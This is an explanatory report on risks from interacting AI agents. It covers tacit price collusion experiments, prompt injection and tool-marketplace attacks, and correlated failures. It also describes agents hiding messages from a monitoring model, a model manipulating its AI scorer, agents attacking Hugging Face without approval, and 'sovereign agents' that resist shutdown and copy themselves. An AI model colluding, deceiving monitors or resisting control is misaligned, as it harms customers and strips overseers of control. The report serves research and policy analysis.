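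Limits on permissions also reduce the harm from prompt injection. David C endorses a rule from other security researchers that a model processing someone's text should have only the privileges that person would have. An agent reading e-mail from strangers would then have no access to payments. But people want an e-mail agent to act on what others send, for example by paying an invoice or accepting an invitation. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, he suggests that the application may be a poor use for a language model.

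Some harmful actions also need only the permissions the task requires. Dziemian and colleagues designed the harmful actions in their competition to be close to what the agent was already doing. An agent that sorts e-mail has to be able to mark messages as read, so permission settings can't stop it from hiding the contract deadline without also blocking its work.

Backups restore data, but they cannot recall a confidential file once a stranger has it, or a message that the recipient has read.

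Confirmation before irreversible steps helps only if software outside the model enforces it. The rules at PocketOS showed that instructing the model is not enough. Instructions can also get lost when a long task reaches the limit of how much text a model can process at once. The harness may then replace earlier text with a summary, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* warns that a line such as "confirm before acting" can drop out. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete itself, such as a text message to the owner. The owner would still have to read the message carefully, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

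These precautions do little to help the two volunteers with 200 changes in their queue. An agent needs only an ordinary account to propose a change, and its user would gladly confirm the submission. The volunteers can close the change with one click, but by then they have already spent half an hour reading it.

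## What goes wrong when agents deal with each other?

In most tests, an agent deals with a person, a script or a mock website. After release, it may also deal with other agents. A shopping agent may haggle with a seller's agent, two companies' pricing agents may watch each other's prices, and the agents on Moltbook answer one another's posts. A tester who examines one agent at a time won't see these exchanges.

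Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the possible failures by what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal choose actions that do not fit together.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals reach a result that at least one of them could improve on without making another worse off.
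- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where other people need them to compete, as in a market.

Agents can conflict in this sense without being hostile. An assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. If thousands of assistants did this, restaurants would turn people away and then stand half empty. Hammond and colleagues also cite GovSim, a benchmark in which groups of agents share a fishing lake or a pasture, or must limit industrial pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases.

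The same researchers list seven risk factors, which overlap and can contribute to any of the three failures.

| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another does not | A buyer's agent cannot trust a seller's agent about the condition of a used car, so a fair sale falls through |
| Network effects | Small changes spread through the connections between agents | News articles lose accuracy as one AI system after another rewrites them |
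| Selection pressures | Training or customers' choices favour harmful traits | Firms keep the negotiating agents that beat their rivals, and aggressive agents become common |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents' reactions to one another feed on themselves | In 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon drove a biology textbook to 24 million dollars |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make promises that nobody can revoke | An automatic defence system retaliates after a false alarm |
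| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Separate tools for planning research, predicting molecules and making chemicals together design a dangerous compound |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents allow new kinds of attack | An attacker divides a harmful job between two models, neither of which would or could do all of it |

The evidence for these factors is uneven. The textbook's price and the "flash crash" of 2010 are real cases, but both involved much simpler software than today's agents. In the flash crash, the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes, and later studies concluded that trading algorithms made the crash worse but didn't cause it. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of emergent agency speculative, and in early 2025 they knew of no example among language-model agents that posed an obvious risk. Later, in July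 2026, agents exchanged messages during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Two good drivers

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination by training one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move to the left. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. Each trained copy followed its own rules correctly, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

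Reid and colleagues warned that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. One reason is that in a group, many of an agent's inputs come from other agents rather than from a tester. Making each agent more loyal to its user would not solve this. Assistants that reserve every table in town, for example, are already doing what their users want.

Models can also combine their abilities to complete harmful tasks that each would usually fail at alone. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, researchers tried to get models to write code with security flaws. A capable model usually refused, and a weaker model with its safeguards removed usually lacked the skill. Alone, each succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave the difficult but harmless parts to the capable model and the harmful parts to the weaker one, the pair succeeded 43 per cent of the time.

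A model may also behave differently in a group. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, gave GPT-4o ambiguous requests, such as planning a trip to Springfield, a name several towns share. On its own, the model always asked what the user meant. The researchers then used it in chains of agents, where one agent interprets the request and others make bookings or place trades. In four scenarios, each run three times, no agent that could have noticed the ambiguity asked about it. One chain chose one of the Springfields and planned the trip.

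The model passed the test alone and failed in a group, but the other agents may not be the cause. Each agent in the chain also had a narrow role and had to produce a particular kind of output, such as an itinerary or an order. A single agent with the same role might also have stopped asking. Either way, the result would mislead a developer who tested only the bare model.

### How sellers keep prices high without an agreement

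Collusion usually means that firms secretly cooperate at their customers' expense. In explicit collusion, they communicate, for example to agree on a price. In tacit collusion, they keep prices high without communicating, because each expects the others to react if it cuts its price. Customers pay the same high price in both cases, but tacit collusion is harder to prosecute because a violation of competition law generally requires an agreement.

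*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a simulated market in which four shops sell similar products that cost 1 each to supply. If they compete, the price settles at 1.33 and each shop earns 0.08 per round. If all four charge 2.05, the price that maximises their joint profit, each earns 0.20. But a shop that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 takes most of the customers and earns 0.34. If the game lasted only one round, every shop would have a reason to undercut the others.

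When the shops set prices repeatedly, cutting a price can reduce a shop's total earnings. Suppose the other shops respond to any cut by charging 1.33 from then on. The shop that cut its price earns 0.34 once and 0.08 in every later round. After three rounds it has earned 0.50, compared with 0.60 if it had left its price alone.

How much this threat matters depends on how patient the shop is. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, δ, which is how much a unit of profit in the next round is worth now. Keeping the high price is at least as profitable as cutting it when

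0.20/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.34 + 0.08δ/(1 − δ),

which gives δ ≥ 0.54. A shop that values next round's profit at more than about half of this round's does better by not cutting. No shop has to propose anything to the others, and each can honestly say that it set its own price.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a similar model with two sellers. The model predicts that high prices are harder to sustain if one seller is impatient, because that seller gains more from cutting its price. They are also harder to sustain if one seller has poor data on the other's prices, because it cannot reliably detect price cuts and so cannot credibly threaten to punish them.

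Pricing software raised these concerns before language models did. Researchers had shown that simple learning programs could reach high prices in simulated markets without communicating. Evidence also comes from German petrol stations, many of which began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that margins rose by 28 per cent in local markets with two stations. According to Lee, margins rose only after both stations had adopted the software.

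*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that older learning programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. A language model needs only instructions in ordinary language. In an early experiment, first published in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They told the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention coordination. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, and small changes in the prompt's wording affected how much more. The agents often expressed concern about price wars in their written plans, but such explanations are weak evidence, as they were at PocketOS.

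### The same market with different models

Lee ran this kind of experiment with four sellers and newer models, using the cheapest model from each of four companies at its lowest reasoning setting. The agents could not communicate and did not know how customers would respond to prices. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each, and measured the last 50 rounds. In the table, a profit score of 0 is the competitive profit and 100 is what a monopolist would earn.

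| Sellers | Average price | Profit score | Runs in which prices settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92 | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT agents earned low profits because their prices drifted so high that many customers stopped buying. This hurt the sellers, and it hurt the customers who kept buying even more. An inspector who looked only at profits might have wrongly concluded that the market was competitive.

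The agents also punished price cuts less consistently than the theory of punishment predicts. After the first 30 rounds, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time and Claude agents 18 per cent. High prices seem to have lasted partly because the agents stopped adjusting. In mixed markets, this benefited agents that charged slightly less. Gemini agents opened at the highest price and helped keep prices high, but they earned less than the Claude or DeepSeek agents they were paired with. A law that penalised whichever firm raised prices first could therefore miss the firm that profited most.

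An agent's harness, the software that controls what it sees and when it acts, also affects how it sets prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a stricter market in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. In this market, most standard learning programs end up charging close to cost. Language-model agents that set a price every round and could see their rival's full price history kept prices high when they faced copies of themselves. Agents that instead received a summary of how their own prices had performed, and updated their pricing every 25 rounds, moved towards competitive prices.

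Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor cannot judge a pricing agent from its model and prompt alone. A developer could test an agent in the second harness, find competitive prices, and sell it to a customer who uses the first harness. The researchers avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. This is sensible because high prices can harm customers even when the sellers have done nothing illegal.

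### Fifteen runs

Huang and colleagues studied 15 kinds of risk in groups of agents, including tacit collusion. In their test market, three sellers offered the same product, which cost each seller 10 to supply. In each of ten rounds, every seller named a price and could send the others a short message. The seller with the lowest price made the sale, and tied sellers shared it. Competition should have brought the price close to 10. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices trended upwards or if the sale price stayed at 15 or more.

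They tried three prompts, none of which mentioned coordination.

| Prompt | Collusive runs |
| --- | --- |
| The market's rules and the goal of maximising profit | 1 of 5 |
| The same, plus advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| The same advice, plus a patient, reward-seeking persona | 3 of 5 |

These runs show that prices can rise in such a group without an instruction to raise them, but there are too few runs to show how often this happens. After five runs without collusion under the second prompt, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate of collusion is still 45 per cent. The three collusive runs under the third prompt are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

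These results also do not show that the persona made collusion more likely, although the researchers suggest it did. If the second and third prompts had the same effect and three of their ten runs were collusive, all three would fall under the same prompt by chance one time in six. The sellers could also exchange messages, so their behaviour was not strictly tacit, although the researchers use that word. Lee's results are better evidence that prices can rise without any communication.

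### When one agent checks another

Agents can hide information from a company that reads their messages, or has another model read them, by concealing it in ordinary text. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Motwani and colleagues asked one model to pass a secret to another while an equally capable model monitored the exchange. GPT-4 succeeded without detection 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-3.5.

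An agent may also try to manipulate the model that supervises it. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on 120 invented documents that described how to manipulate language models. They asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4 per cent of cases when told that another language model would score the reviews, but never when told that a person would.

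The model was old and the researchers had given it the idea, so the 4 per cent figure can't be applied to current products. But the experiment shows that the choice of supervisor can affect a test's results. If people grade an agent's work before release and a model grades it afterwards, the test could miss this behaviour.

### Fifty contacts or two hundred

Harm can also spread from one agent to the next. Suppose every agent that follows a harmful instruction hidden in a message passes it on to 50 others, each of which has a 1 per cent chance of following it too. Each affected agent affects an average of 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 others. If an attack begins with 100 agents, they affect about 50 more, which affect about 25, and so on, until the spread dies out at about 200 agents in total.

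Now suppose that each agent passes the instruction on to 200 others. Each affected agent then causes an average of 200 × 0.01 = 2 new cases, so the first 100 agents affect 200 more, which affect 400. The tenth step alone adds more than 100,000 cases, if there are that many agents left to reach. In both examples, a test of a single agent would show it resisting the instruction 99 per cent of the time. The examples differ in the number of contacts, which the agent's developer may not know and its customers can change.

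Whether a failure rate is low enough therefore depends on how many contacts each agent has. With 200 contacts each, the spread dies out only if the probability of adoption is below 0.5 per cent. By the 3/n rule, establishing that would take about 600 tests without a failure. With 10,000 contacts each, it would take about 30,000 tests. If Claude Opus 5's 0.2 per cent failure rate against single prompt injections also applied to instructions that agents pass on, the spread would grow once each agent had more than 500 contacts.

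Even when each agent that adopts an attacker's instruction spreads it to two others on average, an attack that starts with one agent dies out about one time in five, because by chance too few of the early contacts adopt the instruction. A company that saw one such attack fade could wrongly conclude that its agents were safe.

The example assumes that every contact is an agent the instruction has not yet reached. In real networks, contacts overlap, which slows the spread, and engineers may notice and block the message. But some agents have far more contacts than others, and an agent whose output many others read could spread the instruction widely.

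Hammond and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues (2024) in which a single manipulated image spread this way through networks of up to a million agents during routine exchanges. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size, as in repeated doubling, where 20 doublings turn one case into more than a million. The researchers had designed the image to spread, and models have changed since 2024, so the result shows that such attacks are possible, but not that they would work on today's agents.

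Errors can build up along a chain of agents without any attacker. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or humorously. After each rewrite, they used the new version to answer ten factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. If the loss was spread evenly, each rewrite removed about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers, which a reviewer of one article might easily overlook.

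### Habits that appear only in groups

Huang and colleagues report that agents in groups, like people, can go along with the majority or defer to whoever seems to be in charge. In repeated discussions, the majority's view tended to win even when the agent chairing the discussion had initially opposed it. When the researchers presented one agent as an authority, others abandoned plans that met the required standards and adopted that agent's position. Testing a single agent cannot reveal either behaviour because there is no majority or authority for it to follow.

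Groups of agents can also settle on a convention that harms everyone. All the Gemini agents in Lee's experiment opened at a price of 3.00, and in 4 of the 20 runs with four Gemini sellers, they stayed there. At that price, each seller earned less than half of what it would have under competition, and customers paid far more. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable, cooperative arrangement that no seller had a reason to leave, although a modest price cut would have brought in many more customers.

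Alliances also need at least three agents. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents A, B and C shared a computer processor that was cheap for 20 hours and expensive afterwards. Each had a ten-hour job in two stages, so only two could finish at the cheap rate. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A moved C ahead of B, sometimes explaining that it was creating an ally. C often moved A forward in return. When moves were free, A and C tended to finish their jobs while B could not afford to. Charging 80 dollars per move made that outcome less common, without any change to the agents.

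A group's design can also help it cooperate. Huang and colleagues had three agents with conflicting social customs negotiate a shared plan. When a neutral agent only summarised their positions, two of three runs stayed far from agreement. When the researchers told it to propose compromises as well, all three came close to full agreement. Three runs per version is a small sample, but the difference was large and appeared early.

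Groups of agents built on different models may also cooperate at different rates over time. In a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes, described by Hammond and colleagues, agents played a game in which cooperation benefits the group, and each new generation inherited the successful strategies of the last. Groups of Claude agents continued to cooperate about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, while Gemini groups often fell below 60 per cent. Groups of GPT-4 agents started at about 70 per cent and then declined, which a test of only the first generation would have missed.

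### Do identical models exaggerate the problem?

Many of these experiments use several copies of one model, with the same instructions and information. Copies may settle on a price unusually easily because each reacts much as the others would. Real firms buy software from different suppliers and have different data and goals. If those differences disrupt collusion, laboratory results will overstate the danger.

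Keppo and colleagues tested this objection with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. They first checked that the agents could find the monopoly and competitive prices in simple one-round problems, and the answers were within 5 per cent of the correct values. They then let the agents compete repeatedly.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents with the same data | 22% |
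| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one running a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and data weakened the effect considerably, as the researchers' model had predicted. A difference in model size did not; the larger model tended to set the high price and the smaller one followed. Adding sellers eventually brought prices down, though three agents charged more than two did.

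Lee's results give the objection less support. Across all the mixed markets, the average profit score was 31, compared with 40 for markets with a single model, and the difference was not statistically significant. Prices were close to competitive when all four models were present, but the drop in profits in those markets was no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons Lee made (p = 0.117). The apparent increase in collusion when Gemini and Claude shared a market was also no longer significant after this correction.

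The two studies also had different results with four sellers. Four identical agents raised prices only modestly in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, while four Claude agents came close to the monopoly price in Lee's. The studies used different models and gave the agents different information about rivals, so a regulator cannot assume that four competing agents are enough to keep prices down.

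Identical agents are also less artificial than the objection suggests, since almost all the products in the index by Staufer and colleagues run on one of three families of models. The evidence from the German petrol stations partly supports both sides. Margins rose outside the laboratory, but only where both competitors had adopted pricing software.

Laboratory markets leave out things that could limit prices, such as new competitors, customers who shop around over time, and managers who notice an odd price. They also leave out things that could raise prices, such as a supplier that gives competing firms the same data. Keppo and colleagues note that Delta Airlines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares. But they say language-model pricing is too recent for large-scale public data to exist, so nobody can yet tell how often it raises the prices real customers pay.

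## What risks come from many agents sharing the same models and services?

If thousands of agents run on the same model, call the same tool or read the same news, one fault can affect them all at once, even if they never exchange messages. This is called correlated failure. Tests of one agent at a time cannot measure it, because two populations of agents can have the same average failure rate but carry very different risks.

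Suppose 10,000 agents are at work, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. On average, 100 fail. How far a day can depart from that average depends on the correlation r between any two agents' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. For n agents that each fail with probability p, the variance of the number failing on the same day is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r].

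The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent agents. The part inside them grows with the number of other agents, so a small correlation has a large effect on the variance in a large population. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is the square root of the variance.

| Correlation r | Average failures a day | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
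| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

A support desk that can handle 150 failures a day will almost never be overwhelmed if agents fail independently. If their failures have a correlation of 0.1, it sometimes will be, perhaps with little warning. For example, the correlation is 0.1 if about 7,100 agents fail on one day in 500 and about 86 fail on each of the other days. Nearly half of all years would have no day with mass failures, so even a full year of records could make the agents look dependable.

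Ordinary software has already failed on many computers at once because they shared a supplier. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The computers crashed because they had all received the same file, not because the fault spread between them. A bad update to a widely used model could be harder to notice, because an agent can start misreading invoices without crashing.

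### Why both firms buy the same software

Sharing a model can do harm even when the model doesn't fail. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* that firms can make worse decisions overall when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than whatever each firm used before.

Suppose, for example, that two firms each have one post to fill and one applicant is outstanding. Screening software recognises her 70 per cent of the time and a human interviewer 50 per cent. The firms choose in random order, and the second picks from whoever is left. Interviewers at different firms judge independently, but the software gives both firms the same ranking. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

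| | Rival uses an interviewer | Rival uses the software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm uses an interviewer | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the software | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the software whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Each then has a 35 per cent chance of hiring her, compared with 37.5 per cent if both had kept their interviewers. If the software overlooks her, both firms reject her, so her chance of getting neither job rises from 25 to 30 per cent.

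Both firms would gain from sharing the software if it recognised her 80 per cent of the time. But the software would outperform a single interviewer in either case, so a test comparing the two would miss the loss, which appears only when a second firm uses the software too.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Firms may make the same mistakes even if they use models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time on a question with four options.

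Models with the same developer or design made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different developers and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that allows for differences in accuracy. It also found that a model acting as a judge tends to favour models similar to itself, which is a problem for companies that use one model to check another's work.

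The 60 per cent figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, so it is not a value of r, which describes how often they fail together. Some of the agreement may also come from badly written questions that mislead every good model. The questions are mostly exam questions, whereas an agent's failure may depend on its tools and permissions. The prompt injection competition described by Dziemian and colleagues is closer to agents' work. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant model often worked on the others too, so an attacker who breaks one model has a good chance of breaking its competitors.

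### A fall that feeds itself

When agents respond to the same event, their responses can make the event worse. Suppose bad news cuts a share's price by 2 per cent, and for every 1 per cent fall, agents sell enough to push the price down another 0.5 per cent. The first fall causes a further fall of 1 per cent, which causes another of 0.5 per cent, and so on, to a total of 4 per cent. If each 1 per cent fall caused a further 0.9 per cent, the total would be 20 per cent. If it caused a further 1 per cent or more, the price would keep falling until other buyers stepped in or the exchange stopped trading.

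Agents that share a model and a news feed are more likely to sell at the same time. When agents have different data, goals and limits, they sell at different times and some of them buy, which keeps their combined response small.

In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the UK financial system, warned about this mechanism. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. It said that autonomous AI could amplify volatility and pressure on liquidity, the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a committee member, also warned that trading agents could collude.

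These warnings concern what could happen as the use of agents expands. CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* cites a Cambridge survey in which 52 per cent of respondents in finance reported using agents, but more than half of those were only running pilots. It lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office work as uses. If that list is typical, a service failing at many banks at once is a more immediate danger than a wave of automated selling.

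The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up after the 2008 crisis, has asked firms to plan for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, quoted in Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). Its letter warns about the risks of the most advanced AI, mainly cyberattacks, but a faulty update could cause similar disruption. Recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services led the Bank of England to advise financial institutions against relying on a single provider of critical software (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

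In a June 2026 draft, the FSB suggested that banks could adapt their staff controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the final version dropped this idea and warned that agents do not reason like humans and that their abilities can change when they receive new tools or prompts. Correlation is another reason to doubt the comparison, because an update to a shared model can cause many agents to start making the same mistake at once, which does not happen with a bank's clerks.

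### From a cloud outage to a traffic jam

A cascade is a failure that spreads from one system to others. The November 2025 Schneier on Security essay *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional cascade set in July 2028. A minor bug disables a major internet provider, and its customers' agents rent servers from other cloud companies. Agents at those companies mistake the surge of requests for an attack and restrict access. Other firms switch to their own computers, and the extra demand for electricity leads agents at power companies to impose blackouts. Self-driving cars lose their connections, pull over and block ambulances. Retail investors' trading agents then worsen the turmoil by trying to profit from it.

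Every agent in the story does what its owner wanted. The story is useful for finding connections that nobody has tested, but it doesn't show how likely such a chain of events is. The chain would break if any one link failed, for example if the power company had spare capacity or the cars could drive without a connection.

One link resembles Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025. According to Amazon, two copies of a program kept a database service's internet addresses up to date. One copy was running late and put an outdated plan in place. The other deleted that plan as obsolete, which left the service without an address until engineers repaired it by hand. Many other services failed because they depended on the database. Neither copy was an AI agent, but both did routine work that was safe except in that order.

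The essay also criticized governments for hardly discussing failures across whole systems of agents. The statements by the Bank of England and the FSB show that this had changed within a year, at least in finance.

Some cascades may take years. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) identifies 17 risks from past research and imagined scenarios and sorts them into seven categories. Two of the risks, herding and strong coupling, fit the sudden failures described so far. Others, such as the spread of an early mistake through a network of agents, build up gradually.

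In one scenario, an agent at a welfare office wrongly labels an applicant "high risk". The label reaches other departments through shared databases, and their agents treat it as evidence. The applicant faces more checks and delays, and stops applying for some benefits. The system interprets the drop in applications as a drop in need, so the budget shrinks. Five departments that agree about the applicant appear to have reached independent judgements, but they are all relying on the first agent's mistake.

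The scenario draws on real automated systems, including a Dutch fraud-detection program called SyRI and Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which a Royal Commission found to be neither fair nor legal. Those cases show that automated decisions can harm many people before anyone stops them. The network of agents that would pass the error on is an extrapolation from these cases.

### One shop for everybody's tools

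Many agents get their tools from shared marketplaces, where anyone can publish or install them. This saves developers from each writing their own calendar connection, but it also lets one bad tool reach thousands of agents through a channel their users trust. A tool usually comes with a description that goes into the model's input, so a malicious tool can steal data directly through its code or use its description to give the agent instructions.

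OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer. Its marketplace, ClawHub, offers "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that teach the agent a task. In February 2026, the security company Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had examined were malicious, and it traced 335 of these to a single campaign. The skills posed as useful aids, such as tools for managing cryptocurrency, and included instructions to install an extra program, which on Apple computers stole passwords and other data.

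About 12 per cent of the skills examined were malicious. This figure doesn't measure how many users were harmed, because attackers can publish hundreds of skills that hardly anyone installs. The more informative finding is that one campaign was behind nearly all of the malicious skills, which shows how easily a single attacker can fill a shared marketplace.

A shared marketplace can also help with defence, because removing a harmful skill there protects everyone who has not yet installed it. OpenClaw soon began scanning new skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, but it acknowledged that the scans may miss a skill that misdirects the agent in ordinary language. Reviewing a tool once is also not enough, because its publisher can change it later, and the agent may then use a version that the developer never tested.

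### Whose agent is it?

A few companies own both popular agents and the shops, search engines or app stores where agents do their work. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) warn that such companies could use their agents to collect more data, make it harder for users to leave and favour their own services. They want people to have agents that answer to them, which they think will require public access to capable models, open technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out rivals.

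The best evidence for this concern predates AI agents. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google 2.42 billion euros for favoring its own shopping service over competitors in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over Comet shows that a platform may try to keep out an agent it does not control, although Amazon had a reasonable complaint because the agent did not identify itself. Neither case shows an agent secretly working against its user.

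A small bias in an agent would be hard for users to detect. Suppose an AI travel agent has to choose between two equally good hotels, only one of which pays the agent's owner a commission, and it picks that one 55 per cent of the time. A tester would need about 780 such choices to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A user who books ten hotels a year would need 78 years to collect that many. The developer could run the test in an afternoon but has little reason to publish the result.

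Agents can also distort a market without any hidden loyalty. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated an economy in which customers' agents dealt with agents for competing businesses. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as having a better product. Businesses in such a market would have a strong incentive to invest in speed.

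In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had agents shop in a mock online store. The agents often concentrated on a few products and ignored others entirely, and a new version of a model could sharply change which products sold. If many customers used the same model, an update could suddenly cut a manufacturer's sales even if its product and price stayed the same. Each customer's purchase would still look reasonable. These experiments used simulated markets without established brands or repeat customers, so real effects may be smaller.

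### Forty accounts, one author

People often judge what others think by counting how many people express each view. Suppose 160 people discuss a local planning decision online, with 80 on each side. If someone then adds 40 agent accounts that all support the plan, the discussion appears to favour it by 120 to 80, even though the 40 extra opinions come from one source.

When people ran fake accounts by hand, each one took work, and copied messages gave many of them away. An agent can give every account its own style and history and keep up conversations for months. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of such agents could create a false appearance of public agreement. In a report described in Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*, the UK's Alan Turing Institute warns of personalised influence campaigns.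 Both warnings are forecasts based on what the technology can do.

In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on social networks. Claude wrote for the accounts and decided when each should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but Anthropic found no content that had gone viral. The case shows that a model can coordinate a campaign, but not that the campaign changed anyone's mind. Campaigns that escape detection may work better or worse than those that companies find.

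Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can out-persuade expert humans, so it is plausible that such campaigns could influence readers. However, their participants were taking part in a study, while people on social networks can scroll past. Pre-deployment tests have difficulty with these campaigns because a single comment in favour of a planning decision is harmless, and a model should be willing to write it. The deception comes from using many accounts, which a test of one request does not cover. Anthropic's simulated influence operation for Opus 5.5 comes closer because it tests planning across a whole campaign, but it measures what the model can do, not how readers would respond.

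### Agents without an owner

All the agents discussed so far have an owner who could switch them off. In November 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report by Ben Hayum on "sovereign agents", which would keep themselves running without human oversight. Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) summarises the report as arguing that the next big risk is agents that never stop.

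Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, a Romanian account of the report, describes three ways an agent could become sovereign: someone could instruct it to survive, someone could give it a task so long or difficult that it never ends, or the agent could conclude that continuing to exist is the best way to complete its task. Hayum warns that such agents could obtain computing power, copy themselves across networks and resist attempts to stop them. If they built an untraceable, decentralised infrastructure, the loss of control could be irreversible.

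To keep running without an owner, an agent would need a model that nobody could take away and computers to run it on. A company that supplies a model over the internet can cut off a customer, so in practice the agent would need its own copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It could use weights that a developer has published, or steal unpublished ones. If the model needs eight specialised chips that rent for 2 dollars an hour each, running it costs 384 dollars a day, or about 140,000 dollars a year. The agent would have to earn that money or steal the computing power.

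No case so far combines all of this. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted without any person's approval, but they kept running on OpenAI's machines, where staff could have stopped them. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* calls them rogue but not sovereign and points out that they did not copy their weights or try to obtain other computers.

The developers of Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, claimed to have created AI that could pay for its own existence, reproduce and evolve without human help. Hayum acknowledges that agents' abilities were still limited at that time but says they have advanced considerably since. A forum post, *ode to tunnel vision*, points to Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents on a blockchain created further agents with little human oversight. In his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark describes a prototype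 virus that uses an AI model to break into computers and then runs the model on their chips. Researchers built it to study the threat. Controls on payments would not stop such software, because it uses other people's computers without paying for them.

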